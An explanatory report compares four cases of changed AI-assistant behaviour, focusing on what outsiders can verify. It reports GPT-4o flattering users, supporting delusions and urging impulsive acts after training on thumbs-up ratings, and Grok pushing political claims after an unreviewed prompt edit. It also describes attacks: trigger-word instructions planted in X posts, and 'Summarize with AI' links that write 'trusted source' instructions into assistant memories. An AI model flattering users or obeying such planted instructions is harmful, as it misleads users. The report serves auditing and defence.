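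On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began telling users about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), one user had asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player. When users objected, Grok apologised and then brought up South Africa again.

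From outside, several explanations seemed possible. Musk had often promoted the same claims, so xAI might have changed the instructions or the weights on purpose. An employee might have acted alone. Someone outside the company might also have influenced Grok through posts on X, which it searched before answering. That February, the developer Simon Willison had described a demonstration in which someone published a post containing instructions and an invented word, and Grok followed the instructions whenever a user typed that word. But this method depended on the user typing the invented word, so it was a poor explanation for the replies in conversations about dogs and baseball.

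xAI gave its answer on 15 May, in a statement that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* printed in full. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. That person had bypassed xAI's review of prompt changes. xAI restored the earlier prompt within about two days of the edit.

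xAI did not name the person, publish the altered text or explain how the person had avoided the review. Its statement is therefore the only evidence outsiders have that nobody with authority approved the edit. Grok also gave a "rogue employee" as the cause when a user asked, but this adds no evidence, because Grok searches X and could have picked up the explanation there.

In a similar earlier case, in February 2025, Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*, the company reversed that edit as soon as users began pointing it out. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineering lead, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. If so, the employee resembles the shop manager who corrected the returns address,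 except that this edit hid information from the public.

After the May incident, xAI promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share files and record each change to them.

### Whether the published prompts stayed current

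In July 2025, within two months of xAI starting to publish Grok's prompts, Grok posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". This was the first serious test of the public record. Willison read the published prompt and guessed which lines were responsible, but a later post from Grok's account attributed the replies to different lines, including one describing Grok as not afraid to offend the politically correct. That line did not appear in the published history. Gruber (2025) pointed out that publication had been xAI's main argument for trusting it after May, and that the company had evidently not published every change.

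Willison recommended that xAI's system publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live, instead of relying on staff to copy it. xAI did publish two further corrections that month, but the later evidence suggests that updates became rare:

- In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with releasing its prompts regularly. A copy of xAI's GitHub page from that autumn gave 2 September as the date of the latest update.
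- At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page from a service that tracks code repositories, put the last change six months earlier.
- In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products.

In July 2026, xAI published the system prompt of its coding agent, Grok Build, along with the program's code. But it released everything in one batch, so nobody outside the company can see how the prompt had changed before then.

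On this evidence, xAI has probably not kept the published Grok prompts current. The live prompts may have stayed the same for six months, but a reader of the repository can't tell an unchanged prompt from an unpublished change. If xAI regularly sent an outsider a signed digest of the live prompt, the outsider could tell whether it had changed.

Even a complete set of prompts would not reveal other causes of a change in behaviour. The Decoder described tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. Retraining could have caused the change. Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, doubted that a prompt edit alone could explain the July replies, because a small edit does not make other companies' models produce racist replies.

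xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, lists system prompts among the safeguards that enforce its refusal policy, so an unreviewed edit could remove a safety measure as well as introduce a political message. After a critical incident, the company commits itself to investigating the causes, but only says that it "may" perform a post-mortem, and it does not promise to publish one.

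### GPT-4o and the approved update

In late April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that it had begun to flatter them. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea uncritically and even supported delusions. OpenAI later acknowledged that the model, GPT-4o, had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Users had little information about why ChatGPT's behaviour had changed, because OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it proactively. The cause could have been new weights, a new system prompt, or ChatGPT's memories of each user. People could also have trained the model to flatter by coordinating their ratings, as in the thumbs-up attack that Banerjee and Aarne describe.

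OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it said that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed on 2 May, described a more complicated cause. OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory. One was a new reward signal (a score that training teaches the model to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

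The second account also includes a timeline:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

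The problem appeared with the new version and OpenAI solved it by restoring the old one, which is good evidence that the update caused the change. This is much weaker evidence about which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI could have tested that by training versions that each left out one change, but it does not report doing so and calls its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether it looked for coordinated ratings. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, users' ordinary preference for agreeable answers is a far more plausible source of the bias than an organised campaign. That is only a judgement of likelihood, so an auditor would still want to see which accounts supplied the ratings.

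OpenAI had authorised and tested the update. Automated tests of its behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the update.

OpenAI responded by adding a check for sycophancy to its release tests and allowing behaviour problems to block a release, even when staff can't measure them precisely. It also planned an opt-in trial phase for users and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

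### Claude and three overlapping faults

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had become worse, while others saw no problem. A few who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some received code with obvious errors.

When users complained that Anthropic's models had become worse, the complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback. If the decline was real, Anthropic might have changed the models, reduced their quality to save computing power, or made a mistake, or someone might have tampered with them. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load and traced the complaints to three bugs.

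The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's system started sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a coming version that could handle much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change to the way traffic was shared among servers misdirected many more. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one message misdirected. Some had many, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same wrong server.

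On 25 August, Anthropic introduced a faulty setting on one type of chip. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which caused stray Thai and Chinese characters in the output.

The third bug was harder to find. Anthropic had rewritten the code that chooses each token, and the new version exposed an error in the compiler for the same chips. The error sometimes made a fast routine for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the error until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. The error came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.

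On 29 August, a traffic change that was harmless in itself exposed many more people to a bug that was already 24 days old, and complaints jumped. The jump could easily have misled an investigator who looked only at that day's changes.

Anthropic had records of its deployments but could not connect them to the complaints. Its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also limited when engineers could read users' conversations, so they had trouble finding examples to reproduce. The problem would have been hard to detect from outside too. While 0.8% of requests were going to the wrong server, an hourly test sent at random would have reached one only about once in five days.

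Anthropic's best evidence came from reproducing the errors. Its engineers wrote a short program that triggered the compiler error on the affected chips and gave correct results on ordinary processors. The postmortem includes pieces of code that other engineers can examine, so they don't have to rely as much on Anthropic's word for this part of the explanation. Anthropic also disclosed that it could not reproduce the third bug on Sonnet 4, but removed the faulty code there as a precaution.

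Anthropic opened its investigation in late August and made its main repairs between 2 and 12 September. Its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the incident as resolved on 17 September, 43 days after the first bug appeared. The company has since replaced the fast routine with an exact one and added a test for unexpected characters. It also promised to run quality checks continuously on the servers that customers use.

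According to Anthropic, these bugs were in routing, server settings and the software around the models. A digest of each model's weights would probably have matched throughout, so an auditor who checked only the weights would have found nothing wrong.

### Links that write to an assistant's memory

The OpenAI and Anthropic cases began with complaints, but in the memory-poisoning case Microsoft does not report that any user noticed a change. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (10 February 2026) describes websites with a button labelled "Summarize with AI". The button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company behind the website as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

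Microsoft's researchers counted the 50 attempts by 31 companies from links to AI assistants that they saw in 60 days of email traffic. Each attempt is a different prompt, and their report's introduction gives the number as "over 50". The companies were real businesses in 14 industries, including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. The researchers traced the practice to free, ready-made tools, including CiteMET, a software package that its promoters advertise as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

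Microsoft observed attempts to use links to plant instructions in assistants' memories. It also showed, with an invented website, how an assistant could save such an instruction. It did not count how many people clicked the real links, how many assistants stored the instruction, or how many later recommendations changed. The report's example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a poisoned memory is hypothetical. Microsoft acknowledges that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier.

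If a user later noticed that an assistant kept recommending one company, the memory entry alone might not be enough to identify the cause. The user might have asked the assistant to remember the company, or clicked a button that sent that request. The channel label would be "user" in both cases. Hossain and colleagues found the same weakness with pasted text.

The link itself is better evidence. Microsoft gives security teams searches for links to assistants containing words such as "remember", "trusted" or "cite", and another search that checks who clicked them. An innocent prompt may contain the same words, and a click does not prove that the assistant saved anything, so the team still has to check the stored memories. The searches also cover no more than the last 30 days in the product Microsoft uses as its example, so they would miss a click that planted a memory two months ago, even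 if that memory were still active.

Microsoft doesn't trace any single memory from the click to its removal, so we can't tell how long the poisoning lasted. It lists three protections for its own assistant, Copilot: filters for known attacks, separation of outside content from users' instructions, and a page where users can read and delete saved memories. It can't add these to other companies' assistants.

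### Comparing the four cases

The times run from the start of the problem to its repair.

| Case | Reported cause | First noticed by | Evidence open to outsiders | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | A prompt edit that bypassed review | Users and a reporter | xAI's statement, without the altered text or a log | About two days |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | An approved update, trained partly on users' ratings | Users and OpenAI's own monitoring | Two accounts from OpenAI, with dates | About five days |
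| Claude, August to September 2025 | Three infrastructure bugs | Users | Anthropic's postmortem, with dates and some code | About six weeks |
| Assistants' memories, reported February 2026 | Companies' links with hidden instructions | Microsoft's researchers | The wording of the prompts, but no count of altered memories | Unknown |

The speed of each repair seems to have depended more on how conspicuous and consistent the change was than on whether anyone intended it. Grok's replies were absurd and public, while Claude's faults were intermittent and most users saw nothing wrong for weeks. If the person who edited Grok's prompt had asked for a slight bias only in answers about South Africa, the edit might have lasted much longer.

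Case reports include only the changes that somebody noticed, so an auditor can't use them to estimate how common tampering is. One of the four cases was an unauthorised edit by an apparent insider, but it would be a mistake to use 25%, or any figure derived from such a list, as the starting probability of tampering. Successful slow attacks would matter most for that figure, and they are the least likely to become public.

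Most of the explanations also come from companies with an interest in them. An unauthorised edit is less embarrassing for xAI's management than an approved one, and Anthropic was answering suspicions that it had reduced quality deliberately. Microsoft sells the security software it recommends for finding poisoned links. OpenAI's admission that it overruled its testers' doubts is more credible because it reflects badly on the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has checked it against internal records.

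Secondary accounts can add errors. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, puts the number of companies at over 50, apparently confusing the number of prompts with the number of companies behind them, which was 31. The Future of Life Institute dates Grok's February 2025 incident to 2024. An auditor who uses past cases to judge a new one should therefore check the original report and ask the operator for the log entry, the approval and the altered text behind it.
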